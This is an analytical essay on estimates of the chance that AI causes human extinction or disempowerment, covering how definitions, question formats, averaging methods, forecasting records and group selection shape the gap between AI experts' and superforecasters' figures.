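Christiano's 2026 estimate of 50% assumes that the world does little to slow down. The better comparison is therefore Christiano's 2023 statement that the chance would be about 50% if nobody tried to prevent a takeover. Comparing the 2026 estimate with the earlier 22% would be misleading, because the 22% allowed for such efforts and had no calendar deadline. The clear change is that the estimate now has a three-year deadline.

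### Whether a comfortable future can be doom

Someone can have a low p(doom) and still be nearly certain that humanity will lose most of its potential. If AIs left humans the solar system, where everyone lived well, and took the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, many people would say that humanity had escaped doom. On a common reading of Bostrom's definition, it would have suffered an existential catastrophe, because it would have lost almost all of its potential. One forum writer concludes that a person could consistently give 20% to doom and 90–98% to an existential catastrophe. The writer suspects that some optimists state the low number in public while expecting futures that would justify the high one.

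*Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a critique of the worried side, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. But it says that most of the value at stake is at risk from something other than extinction.

An obvious reply is that people who are flourishing aren't doomed. Most of us judge the future by comparing it with the present, and a world without poverty or disease would be a great improvement even if someone else owned the other galaxies. In ordinary English, an existential threat to a country is one that could destroy it, not one that only limits its growth. People might also decide, without any AI forcing them, that settling other galaxies would take too many resources, and it would be strange to call them doomed for that.

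Defenders of Bostrom's usage answer that the word "extinction" already exists, and that the broader term reminds people what else they could lose. Some sceptics doubt that the comfortable future is realistic, since an AI would have to be ruthless enough to take the universe but considerate enough to leave humans alone. If they are right, the two definitions will give similar probabilities. But sceptics and people who expect that future still need to use the same definitions to understand each other's estimates.

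Bostrom's wording may not cover this outcome, because it refers to intelligent life that began on Earth, and AIs built by humans would arguably qualify. If they used the galaxies well, Earth's intelligent life would have fulfilled its potential, though humans would have had little part in it. Whether this future is a catastrophe therefore depends on what the AIs value and on whether their lives, or those of any beings they create, are worth anything.

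*Existential risk is badly named* proposes replacing the term with four: extinction, collapse, flawed realisation (humanity develops, but badly) and plateauing (it stops developing). It argues that extinction and collapse are bad on many more moral theories than the other two. This is mostly right, but Greaves notes exceptions. On some theories, there is little harm in people never coming to exist, so early extinction may not be enormously bad. Supporters of those theories could still regard a permanent tyranny as a catastrophe, because people would live under it.

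Evidence about how people use "doom" is thin. In an informal online poll, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The organiser did, and estimated that AGI would have a 15% chance of causing mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowering humans without mass loss of life. The organiser's p(doom) is therefore 75% by their own definition and 15% by the one most respondents preferred.

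People who care mainly about the very long run have little reason to distinguish extinction from a loss of control that humans survive. Greenblatt thinks it should hardly change anyone's actions whether a takeover would cause extinction 10% or 90% of the time, and Christiano said in 2023 that the difference mattered little to his own priorities. This may be why AI safety specialists often give one number for both outcomes, but a reader who wants to know whether their children will survive needs a separate estimate for each.

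### The gap between experts and forecasters for each outcome

If superforecasters gave low numbers mainly because killing everyone is difficult, they should be closer to worried experts on broader outcomes. The 2022 tournament and the 2023 debate both allow a check:

| Study | Outcome | AI experts or concerned group | Superforecasters or sceptics | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
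| 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| 2023 | Extinction or collapse by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 170 |
| 2023 | AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| 2023 | Extinction, loss of half the population or very low well-being, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| 2023 | The same harms within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

Within each study, the ratio falls as the outcome gets broader. In the debate, broadening the outcome while keeping the 2100 deadline lowers the ratio from 170 to under 5. Extending the deadline by about nine centuries then lowers it to 1.3. So the choice of outcome matters more here than the choice of deadline.

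The two groups were worried about different futures, since most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from futures in which people survive but are miserable. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) says that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe in the next 1,000 years. That is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the sceptics expect AI to kill everyone eventually.

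The ratio also falls partly because no estimate can exceed 100%. When the sceptics give 30%, the ratio can't be higher than about 3.3, however worried the other group is.

Comparisons between the two studies are much less reliable. The institute chose the debate's participants for their opposing views, so a large ratio was almost guaranteed. The increase in the ratio for the narrowest outcome, from 8 in 2022 to 170 in 2023, therefore doesn't mean that experts and superforecasters disagreed more than before. For the same reason, the ratio of 1.3 doesn't show that AI experts and superforecasters in general agree about the next thousand years. The tournament had no question with such a long horizon.

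The tournament's experts gave 3% for extinction, while the safety specialists gave 25% for extinction or disempowerment. The individual breakdowns suggest roughly how much of that difference comes from the definition. Christiano's estimate for a broader outcome was a little over twice the one for a deadly outcome, Greenblatt's was about four times as high, and the poll organiser's was five times as high. Multiplying 3% by those factors gives between 7% and 15%. If the factors apply to the tournament's experts, which nobody has tested, the definition accounts for a good part of the difference. The rest would come from who was asked, what those people had seen by 2026, and the specialists' inclusion of causes other than AI.

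No outcome in the table includes a peaceful and permanent loss of control. Counting it would probably not have led the debate's two groups to agree about this century, because the median sceptic did not expect AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future until 2450.

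## How percentages, odds and averages change the answer

The way a researcher asks for a probability can change the answer enormously, even when the outcome and deadline stay the same. During the 2022 tournament project, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed members of the public, whose median estimate for AI-caused human extinction by 2100 was 2%. When the institute asked the same people again in a different format, the median was 1 in 30 million.

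### The experiment on the public

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and first asked them for percentages. Their median estimates for human extinction by 2100 were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI. Both fell between the superforecasters' and experts' medians. In Rodriguez and Harris's podcast episode, Karger says his first thought was that the institute could have just asked random people on the internet.

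In the follow-up survey, participants saw about ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. With a world population of eight billion, that reduces the expected loss from 160 million lives to about 270.

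The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for all causes in the first survey and 50% in the second, so the ratio hardly changed.

The institute changed the answer format and added a list of examples at the same time, so the experiment can't show which change lowered the answers. The format may have mattered because people mostly see percentages used for fairly open questions, such as who will win an election, and odds used for unlikely events, such as winning a lottery. The examples may have caused anchoring, the tendency to give an answer close to a number one has just seen. Percentages may also anchor people, by making them think of whole numbers between 1 and 99. Participants were also answering for the second time, and some may have taken the list as a hint that their first answers were too high.

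Separating the effect of the odds format from the effect of seeing rare events would take at least two more groups. One group would see the same rare events as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and answer in percentages. The other would see only common events, such as a die landing on five, and answer in the form "1 in X".

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) describes three roughly similar experiments on more ordinary hazards. People gave very different estimates on a "1 in x" scale and an "x in 100,000" scale. Showing them comparison risks did not reduce that difference, but it did tend to reduce large overestimates of rare events. So both of the institute's changes probably mattered, though none of these experiments was about extinction.

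The lower answers aren't necessarily closer to what people believe. When the institute repeated the survey without the rarest examples, several participants chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that AI extinction is very unlikely. Odds also cause mistakes. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing a 1 in 500 chance with a 1 in 700 chance may think the second is more likely, because 700 is the bigger number.

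Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual figure of about 1 in 50,000. Researchers can check answers about stings against death records to learn which question format produces the most accurate estimates. No such records exist for AI extinction, so researchers can't tell whether a list of rare events corrects people's estimates or misleads them.

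Percentages from the public are not very stable either. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier survey of Americans, the most common estimate of the chance of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, more than seven times the institute's 2%.

### Whether experts make the same mistake

Dividing the tournament experts' 3% by 600,000 would be wrong. Most of them had thought about these risks before, so the format was less able to influence them, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, unlike many members of the public. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* discarded answers from people who entered a number above 100 when asked for a percentage.

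The tournament's superforecasters also gave tiny numbers despite the percentage format. Their median for AI extinction by 2030 was one in a million. For 2100, at least a tenth of them gave a probability below 0.00002%, the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate for a different AI catastrophe.

But experience with probabilities is only partial protection. Karger cites Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, as a very smart person who may be poorly calibrated. Asked about the chance that AI causes human extinction, Khan said she was optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered "Maybe like 15%". Superforecasters earned their reputations mostly on questions with much less extreme probabilities. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a reply to the criticism of superforecasting made by the risk theorist Nassim Taleb and colleagues, treats it as unclear how much superforecasting methods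 can improve estimates of rare, high-impact events. An effect much weaker than the effect seen in the public would still matter, since a hundredfold drop would turn the experts' 3% into 0.03%.

In September 2024, Karger said the institute had not yet tried the experiment on experts or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since. A larger study led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov was comparing ways of asking about low probabilities. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways produce more accurate answers than others.

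AI Impacts thinks it is unlikely to be a big problem that researchers in its surveys say 5% when they mean something far smaller. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would naturally choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be odd if they too meant minuscule chances. If seeing examples of rare events made people cut their estimates drastically, respondents who had thought a lot about advanced AI should give lower numbers than the rest, but their numbers are similar or somewhat higher. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that found this effect, and that nobody has shown the lower answers to be more reliable.

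The first of these arguments is a good response to concerns about simple rounding. In the 2022 survey, a quarter of respondents gave an "extremely bad" outcome 0%, so people who thought the risk negligible could easily say so. The argument is weaker if respondents used 5% loosely to mean "unlikely", as Khan seems to have used 15%.

If some people who gave low probabilities really meant zero, the effect on the results depends on whether the median or the mean is used. On AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment in 2023, the median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If everyone who answered less than 10% really meant zero, the median would fall to zero, but the mean would still be at least 10.9%, because answers of 10% or more contribute most of it.

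### Three kinds of average

Suppose five forecasters put the probability of extinction at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median is 1%. The mean is

(0.01% + 0.1% + 1% + 10% + 50%) / 5 = 12.2%

The geometric mean multiplies the five answers and takes the fifth root:

(0.01 × 0.1 × 1 × 10 × 50)^(1/5) ≈ 0.87, or about 0.9%

The median best describes a typical member of the group. It stays at 1% if the highest forecaster says 99% instead of 50%, or if the lowest says one in a billion. A commenter under *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* points out that this protects the tournament's results from a few people who write absurdly small numbers. The drawback is that the median does not reflect how high the worried minority's estimates are.

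The mean makes sense for someone who thinks one of the five forecasters is right but has no idea which. Giving each a one-in-five chance of being right produces an overall probability of 12.2%. But a single forecaster's answer accounts for 10 of those 12.2 percentage points, so the mean is a poor choice if the highest answers may be careless or insincere.

The geometric mean suits a group whose members are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It treats the difference between 0.01% and 0.1% as equal to the difference between 1% and 10%. This makes it very sensitive to tiny probabilities, which people find hardest to judge. If the lowest forecaster says one in a billion, the geometric mean falls tenfold, to 0.09%. If any forecaster says zero, the geometric mean is zero.

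The geometric mean of probabilities also gives different results depending on whether it is applied to extinction or survival. The five forecasters' extinction probabilities have a geometric mean of 0.9%. Their survival probabilities are 99.99%, 99.9%, 99%, 90% and 50%, with a geometric mean of about 85%, which implies a 15% chance of extinction. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converting the result back to a probability avoids this contradiction. It gives about a 1.0% chance of extinction in both cases.

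The choice makes a big difference to the tournament's results as well. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, pooled the AI extinction forecasts of 163 superforecasters and experts of all kinds, and converted each into a constant annual risk for the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. An annual risk r corresponds to a total of 1 − (1 − r)^78, which gives the last column here:

| Statistic, leaving out answers of zero | Annual risk | Total by 2100 |
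| --- | --- | --- |
| 5th percentile | 0.0000012% | 0.00009% |
| Geometric mean | 0.0055% | 0.4% |
| Median | 0.013% | 1% |
| Mean | 0.12% | 9% |
| 95th percentile | 0.59% | 37% |
| Highest | 3.19% | 92% |

(The 9% is the total implied by the average annual risk. The mean of the forecasters' own totals would be somewhat lower.)

The highest of the three averages is 22 times the lowest when measured as annual risk. That is a bigger gap than the factor of 8 between the AI experts' and superforecasters' medians for 2100. A journalist could truthfully report that the participants' average estimate was below 1% or well above it, depending on which average they used.

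Seven participants, six of them superforecasters, gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero. Grilo left these answers out because nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, but supposes that the forecasters meant an extremely low probability. If so, leaving them out makes the group look slightly more worried than it was. Including them requires guessing what probability they meant. If all seven meant one in a million, the geometric mean for 2100 would be about 0.3%, and if they meant one in a quadrillion, it would be about 0.1%.

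### The spread within each group

The 5th and 95th percentiles in the table, about one in a million and 37%, differ by a factor of nearly 400,000. They combine superforecasters and experts, but estimates also varied widely within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The 29 AI experts agreed more closely, but even without two much lower answers, their estimates ranged from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. For extinction by 2030, the AI experts' estimates differed by a factor of up to roughly 10 billion.

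The group medians differ by a factor of 8, or a little under one power of ten, which is small compared with the 5.6 powers of ten between the 5th and 95th percentiles. Knowing that someone is a superforecaster or an AI expert therefore gives only a rough idea of that person's estimate.

The difference between the AI experts and the superforecasters is still probably real. Two groups can differ on average even when they overlap, as men and women do in height, and a large enough sample shows this clearly. The tournament's sample of AI experts was not large, but the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for their estimate (0.49% to 10%) is just above the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

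How much the two groups converged during the tournament also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Karger says that in the first, private stage the median estimates of AI extinction by 2100 were 0.5% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. By the end they were 0.38% and 3%. The gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, partly because news during those months may have caused it.

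## What forecasting records show and why the gap persists

Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but the people who made those forecasts in the 2022 tournament also answered questions with much earlier deadlines. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy, had known outcomes. Neither superforecasters nor experts were clearly more accurate, so these results don't give a reason to trust one group more than the other about extinction.

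### Accuracy in the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart. That is about the difference between the median forecaster and one who is more accurate than 57% of the field, and it could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public were far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

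Besides the public, the institute compared individual superforecasters and experts with two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The forecasters beat neither rule, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A rule that always predicts human survival would also have a perfect record until extinction occurred, so success on questions like these is weak evidence that someone can foresee a break with the past.

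Both groups expected too little from AI, and superforecasters expected less than experts. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
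| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' probabilities were between two and four times the superforecasters'. If the four outcomes were independent, one could multiply the ratios:

2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65

If the four results were independent, together they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models produced all four, so they are closer to one surprise than four. A single surprise of this kind favours the experts by only about 3 to 1.

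The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were also further off on the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. In both fields, the experts expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate. The two sets of experts were mostly different people, but specialists may tend to expect a lot from the technology they study.

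Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any long-term risk. This rules out a strong link but not a weak one. With 169 participants, a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction could easily have produced a result near zero, and 38 questions, most of them not about AI, measure each person's skill only roughly.

More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, so a yes would again count strongly in the experts' favour.

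### AI and the Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The experts gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Superforecasters gave almost exactly the same answer for 2030.

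The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave it 10% or less. Those with low estimates often argued that the problems need deep new concepts, which current AI systems could not produce. One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

AI solved one of the problems a year after the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had shown that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents needed 88 hours and relied heavily on a strategy developed by two Spanish mathematicians. Another AI model then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer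 can check every step.

LEAP's question is still open. For the answer to be yes, the Clay Institute must accept a solution, which it does only after publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The answer for 2027 will therefore be no, even though AI solved one of the problems in September 2026.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, had noticed the two-year rule. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The 2% will score very well, and reading the rules closely is a real forecasting skill. But that skill helps in predicting what the Clay Institute will do and would be no help in predicting the behavior of an advanced AI.

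The two-year rule also led some panel members to lower their short-range forecasts, so those forecasts are a poor guide to what the panel expected from AI. The 2040 forecast is a better guide because a two-year delay matters much less over fifteen years. The median expert gave a 40% chance that AI would not have helped solve a problem in time, but AI had solved one within about twelve months.

Forecasters on Metaculus were no closer. *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) asks when an AI working independently will solve one of the problems and have its proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. In June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes result, the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035.

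A good general forecasting record did not help much either. Murphy and colleagues had accuracy scores from other studies for some of the members of the public in LEAP. On the Millennium question, those with better scores tended to expect slower progress, but the relationship was weak.

### The length of tasks AI can do

METR, the organisation behind the best crux in the 2023 debate, measures AI progress by the difficulty of the software tasks an AI system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and times them. An AI system then attempts the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the human time. The system's 80% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

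A three-hour horizon refers to the time people need for a task, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. Most real work has neither, so a system with a three-hour horizon cannot necessarily do every three-hour job.

When LEAP's Wave 8 opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that more than seven months of 2026 remained. Experts had no advantage over superforecasters here, since both groups expected almost the same small increase.

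People who study these measurements for a living also underestimate progress. On 14 January, Cotra forecast that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best measured model was then at about five hours. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, and Cotra, who had since joined METR, thought the forecast looked much too low.

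That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test the model properly. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasts about AI may therefore become harder to score when the scores would be most useful.

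METR's newer tests also found weaknesses in AI models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. People who think that taking over the world requires good judgement as well as good programming can cite these weaknesses.

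Some forecasts of AI progress have been quite accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that median forecasts were close for most of the tests it covered. Forecasters predicted 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and the best result was 40.7%. Their one large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where their forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

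### Why being wrong about speed need not mean being wrong about extinction

An estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction depends on both how soon powerful AI arrives and what happens afterwards, and none of the results above test forecasts of the second part. Someone in 1950 could have correctly predicted that the world would build tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and still have been wrong to expect a nuclear war by 1980.

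Correcting a mistake about speed often changes the total less than one might expect. Suppose that a superforecaster in 2022 gave a 60% chance to AGI by 2100, thought extinction impossible without it, and put AI extinction at 0.38%. If this person is now certain that AGI will arrive but has not changed their mind about how dangerous it is, the new estimate is

0.38% / 0.60 = 0.63%

Becoming certain that AGI will arrive by 2100 could raise a forecaster's extinction estimate to the experts' 3% only if the forecaster had originally given AGI less than a 13% chance. Most superforecasters thought AGI more likely than not by 2100, so few of them can have started that low.

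In the 2023 debate, for example, the sceptics made the better forecast about whether AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics by 2030. They had thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. Neither side had expected such a success to change its estimate of the risk much.

A mistake about the speed of AI progress is still relevant to a forecaster's estimate of extinction risk, for two reasons. Rapid progress may itself be more dangerous, as LEAP's experts believed. A forecaster who was badly surprised by AI also has reason to suspect that their whole understanding of the technology was wrong, including their view of what it might do. The strength of this second reason depends on why the forecaster was wrong. Someone who dismissed AI as hype should reconsider more than someone who expected rapid progress and thought people would handle it well.

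### Whether AGI dates explain the gap

Different definitions can't explain the gap between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, because both groups answered the same question.

After the tournament, the organisers tested whether the gap arose simply because superforecasters expected AGI later. They asked participants to assume that it arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives the medians for the 78 superforecasters and 21 to 23 AI experts who answered. The estimates in the top row are lower than the tournament's headline figures because they come only from people who took the follow-up survey.

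| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI extinction by 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming explosive growth by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

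(AGI here means that cheap AI can fully replace human labour or transforms the world just as profoundly. Explosive growth means that world output in some year is more than 15% above its previous peak.)

Assuming AI could cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070, the first two rows can be used for a rough estimate of each group's chance of AGI by 2070. It would be 22.5% for the superforecasters (0.225% divided by 1%) and 33% for the experts (2% divided by 6%). The experts would then put the chance of AGI by 2070 about 1.5 times as high as the superforecasters do, and the chance of extinction if it arrives six times as high. Multiplying 1.5 by 6 gives the original ratio of 9, so on this assumption, disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only a small part of the gap.

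The wording changed between the two surveys, however. Tournament participants estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or reduce the population below 5,000. Follow-up respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction", with no cause or threshold specified, which taken literally includes extinction from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The tournament's medians for extinction from any cause by 2100 were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts of all kinds, the same as the follow-up's medians for a world with AGI. The apparent increase may therefore come from the broader question rather than the AGI assumption. Most respondents probably did have AI in mind, since the question began with it. Under either reading, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters'.

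The ratio falls to 3 in the growth version of the question, because the experts were less worried about explosive growth than about AGI. Some may have reasoned, as several participants in the 2023 debate did, that such fast growth is a sign that people have kept AI under control. With only 23 experts, though, a few people could account for the difference between 6% and 3%.

The rows for 2200 suggest that superforecasters and experts disagreed more about how soon extinction might follow AGI than about when AGI would arrive. Assuming AGI by 2070, superforecasters expected two-thirds of the extinction risk through 2200 to fall after 2100, while experts expected only one-seventh to fall then.

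By 2026, LEAP's experts and superforecasters were giving nearly the same dates for AGI, so any remaining gap between their extinction estimates must have another cause.

### Who ends up in each group

The experts may have been worried about AI before they became experts. According to the tournament's organisers, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement, so its members could raise the experts' median even if studying AI did not make people more worried.

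In an extreme case, selection could in principle account for almost the whole gap. If 42% of the 29 AI experts, or 12 people, had attended a meetup and given the 12 highest estimates of extinction, the median without them would be the ninth-lowest of the original 29 answers. That answer was probably near 0.5%, close to the superforecasters' 0.38%, judging by the confidence interval for the experts' median, which started at 0.49%.

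It almost certainly doesn't account for that much, because some people with ties to the movement give low estimates and some without ties give high ones. The calculation only shows that a sample of 29 is too small to rule out a large effect.

A counter-argument is that people who see a danger go to work on it. Many doctors who study pandemics chose the field because they thought pandemics were a serious threat, and few people discard their estimates for that reason. If an able person studies AI, becomes alarmed and then joins a movement that shares the concern, their attendance at its meetups is a result of the evidence and not a sign of bias.

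This is a good reply to anyone who treats the experts' worry as mere group loyalty, but it doesn't show that the experts are right. A doctor who overestimates the risk of pandemics can learn from outbreaks that die out early, but someone who overestimates the risk of AI extinction gets no such correction and may spend years among colleagues who agree.

Superforecasters were also selected, in their case for accuracy on questions about politics and economics. The success of the no-change rule suggests that things usually stay much the same in these areas, so people who expect little change do well on such questions. The same habit would produce a low estimate of extinction risk whether or not the true risk is low.

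### Familiarity with the arguments

People who are less worried may just not know the arguments for worry. Severin Field tested a version of this idea in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts. Two-thirds were academic researchers, and about ten worked on AI safety. Field asked how well they knew various concepts and how much they agreed with statements such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated".

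Many respondents knew little about the arguments. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of instrumental convergence, and only 21% knew it fairly well or well. The paper's abstract misreports the 21% as the share who had heard of it. Even the alignment problem was unfamiliar to a third of respondents, who had at most heard of it.

People who knew these ideas tended to be more concerned. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

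Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The data support this only modestly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Much of that correlation may be due to the safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme. They were both well informed and much more worried than the others. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics.

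Field's survey also included a more direct test, in which each respondent read one of four short texts, assigned at random. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, including an excerpt by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI with no mention of existential risk. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the effects were too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings did not raise concern more than the ordinary article did. A few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, and only 87 people reached this part of the survey, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

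The 2023 debate was a much stronger intervention, yet it hardly changed the sceptics' median estimate. Lack of knowledge may well explain why some AI researchers who have never thought about extinction dismiss it, but it does not explain well why superforecasters still disagreed after studying the arguments for weeks.

Field found that the safety researchers had gaps in their knowledge too, as they knew somewhat less than other respondents about the more technical parts of machine learning. Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% said that such risks are overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

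### How much weight to give each group

The case for trusting superforecasters is that they have a proven record and no career that depends on AI being dangerous. Hadshar suggests that they may also be less prone to groupthink than specialists. But their record is mostly on short-range political and economic questions, and they did worse than the experts on the tournament's AI questions. Their success at reciprocal scoring doesn't prove their forecasts are more accurate either, because it measures how well people predict one another's opinions.

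The case for trusting AI experts rests partly on their answers to those same AI questions, and partly on the far longer time they have spent thinking about the subject. But their more accurate predictions were about test scores, and nobody has a record of predicting whether an AI will try to take power or whether people could stop it. Expertise in machine learning is also of limited help in predicting how governments and armies would respond.

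Even when people know the arguments and agree on the dates, they still seem to disagree, as they did at the end of the 2023 debate, about how far to trust theoretical arguments about something that has never happened. A good forecasting record does not settle this disagreement, because almost every question in such a record is about a kind of event with plenty of precedents.

A reader who can't choose between the groups could average their estimates. Giving equal weight to the tournament experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% produces about 1.7%. Giving the experts three times as much weight produces 2.3%, and doing the same for the superforecasters produces 1.0%. The last figure is well above the superforecasters' estimate because a one-in-four chance that the experts are right contributes 0.75 percentage points. A reader would have to be almost sure that the experts are wrong to stay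 near 0.38%, and neither group's record justifies that much confidence.
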